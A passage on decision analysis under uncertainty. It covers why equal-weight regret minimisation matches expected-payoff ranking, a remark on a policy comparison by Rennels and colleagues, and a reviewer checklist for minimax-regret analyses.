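When all states have equal weight, minimising average regret ranks the options in the same order as maximising average payoff, because the average of the best payoffs is the same for every option. The gap of nearly thirty years between those two policies must therefore come from something else, such as a difference in units or in the policies available. Rennels and colleagues optimised the equal-probability policy separately, and it was not among the 100 candidates. Aversion to regret therefore does not explain all of the difference in speed.

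### A checklist for reviewers

- Did the analyst fix the strategies and rivals before calculating the payoffs, and could the government carry out every strategy listed?
- Which cell sets each strategy's maximum regret, and does anyone seriously expect that rival?
- Does the choice survive the removal of each losing row, and of each column in turn?
- Does the winner also win two-way comparisons with the other strategies?
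- What gamble does the value of C imply, and would the people responsible accept it?
- How likely would each rival have to be for expected value to favour a different strategy?
- Are all the payoffs there, so that a reader can change one and repeat the calculation?
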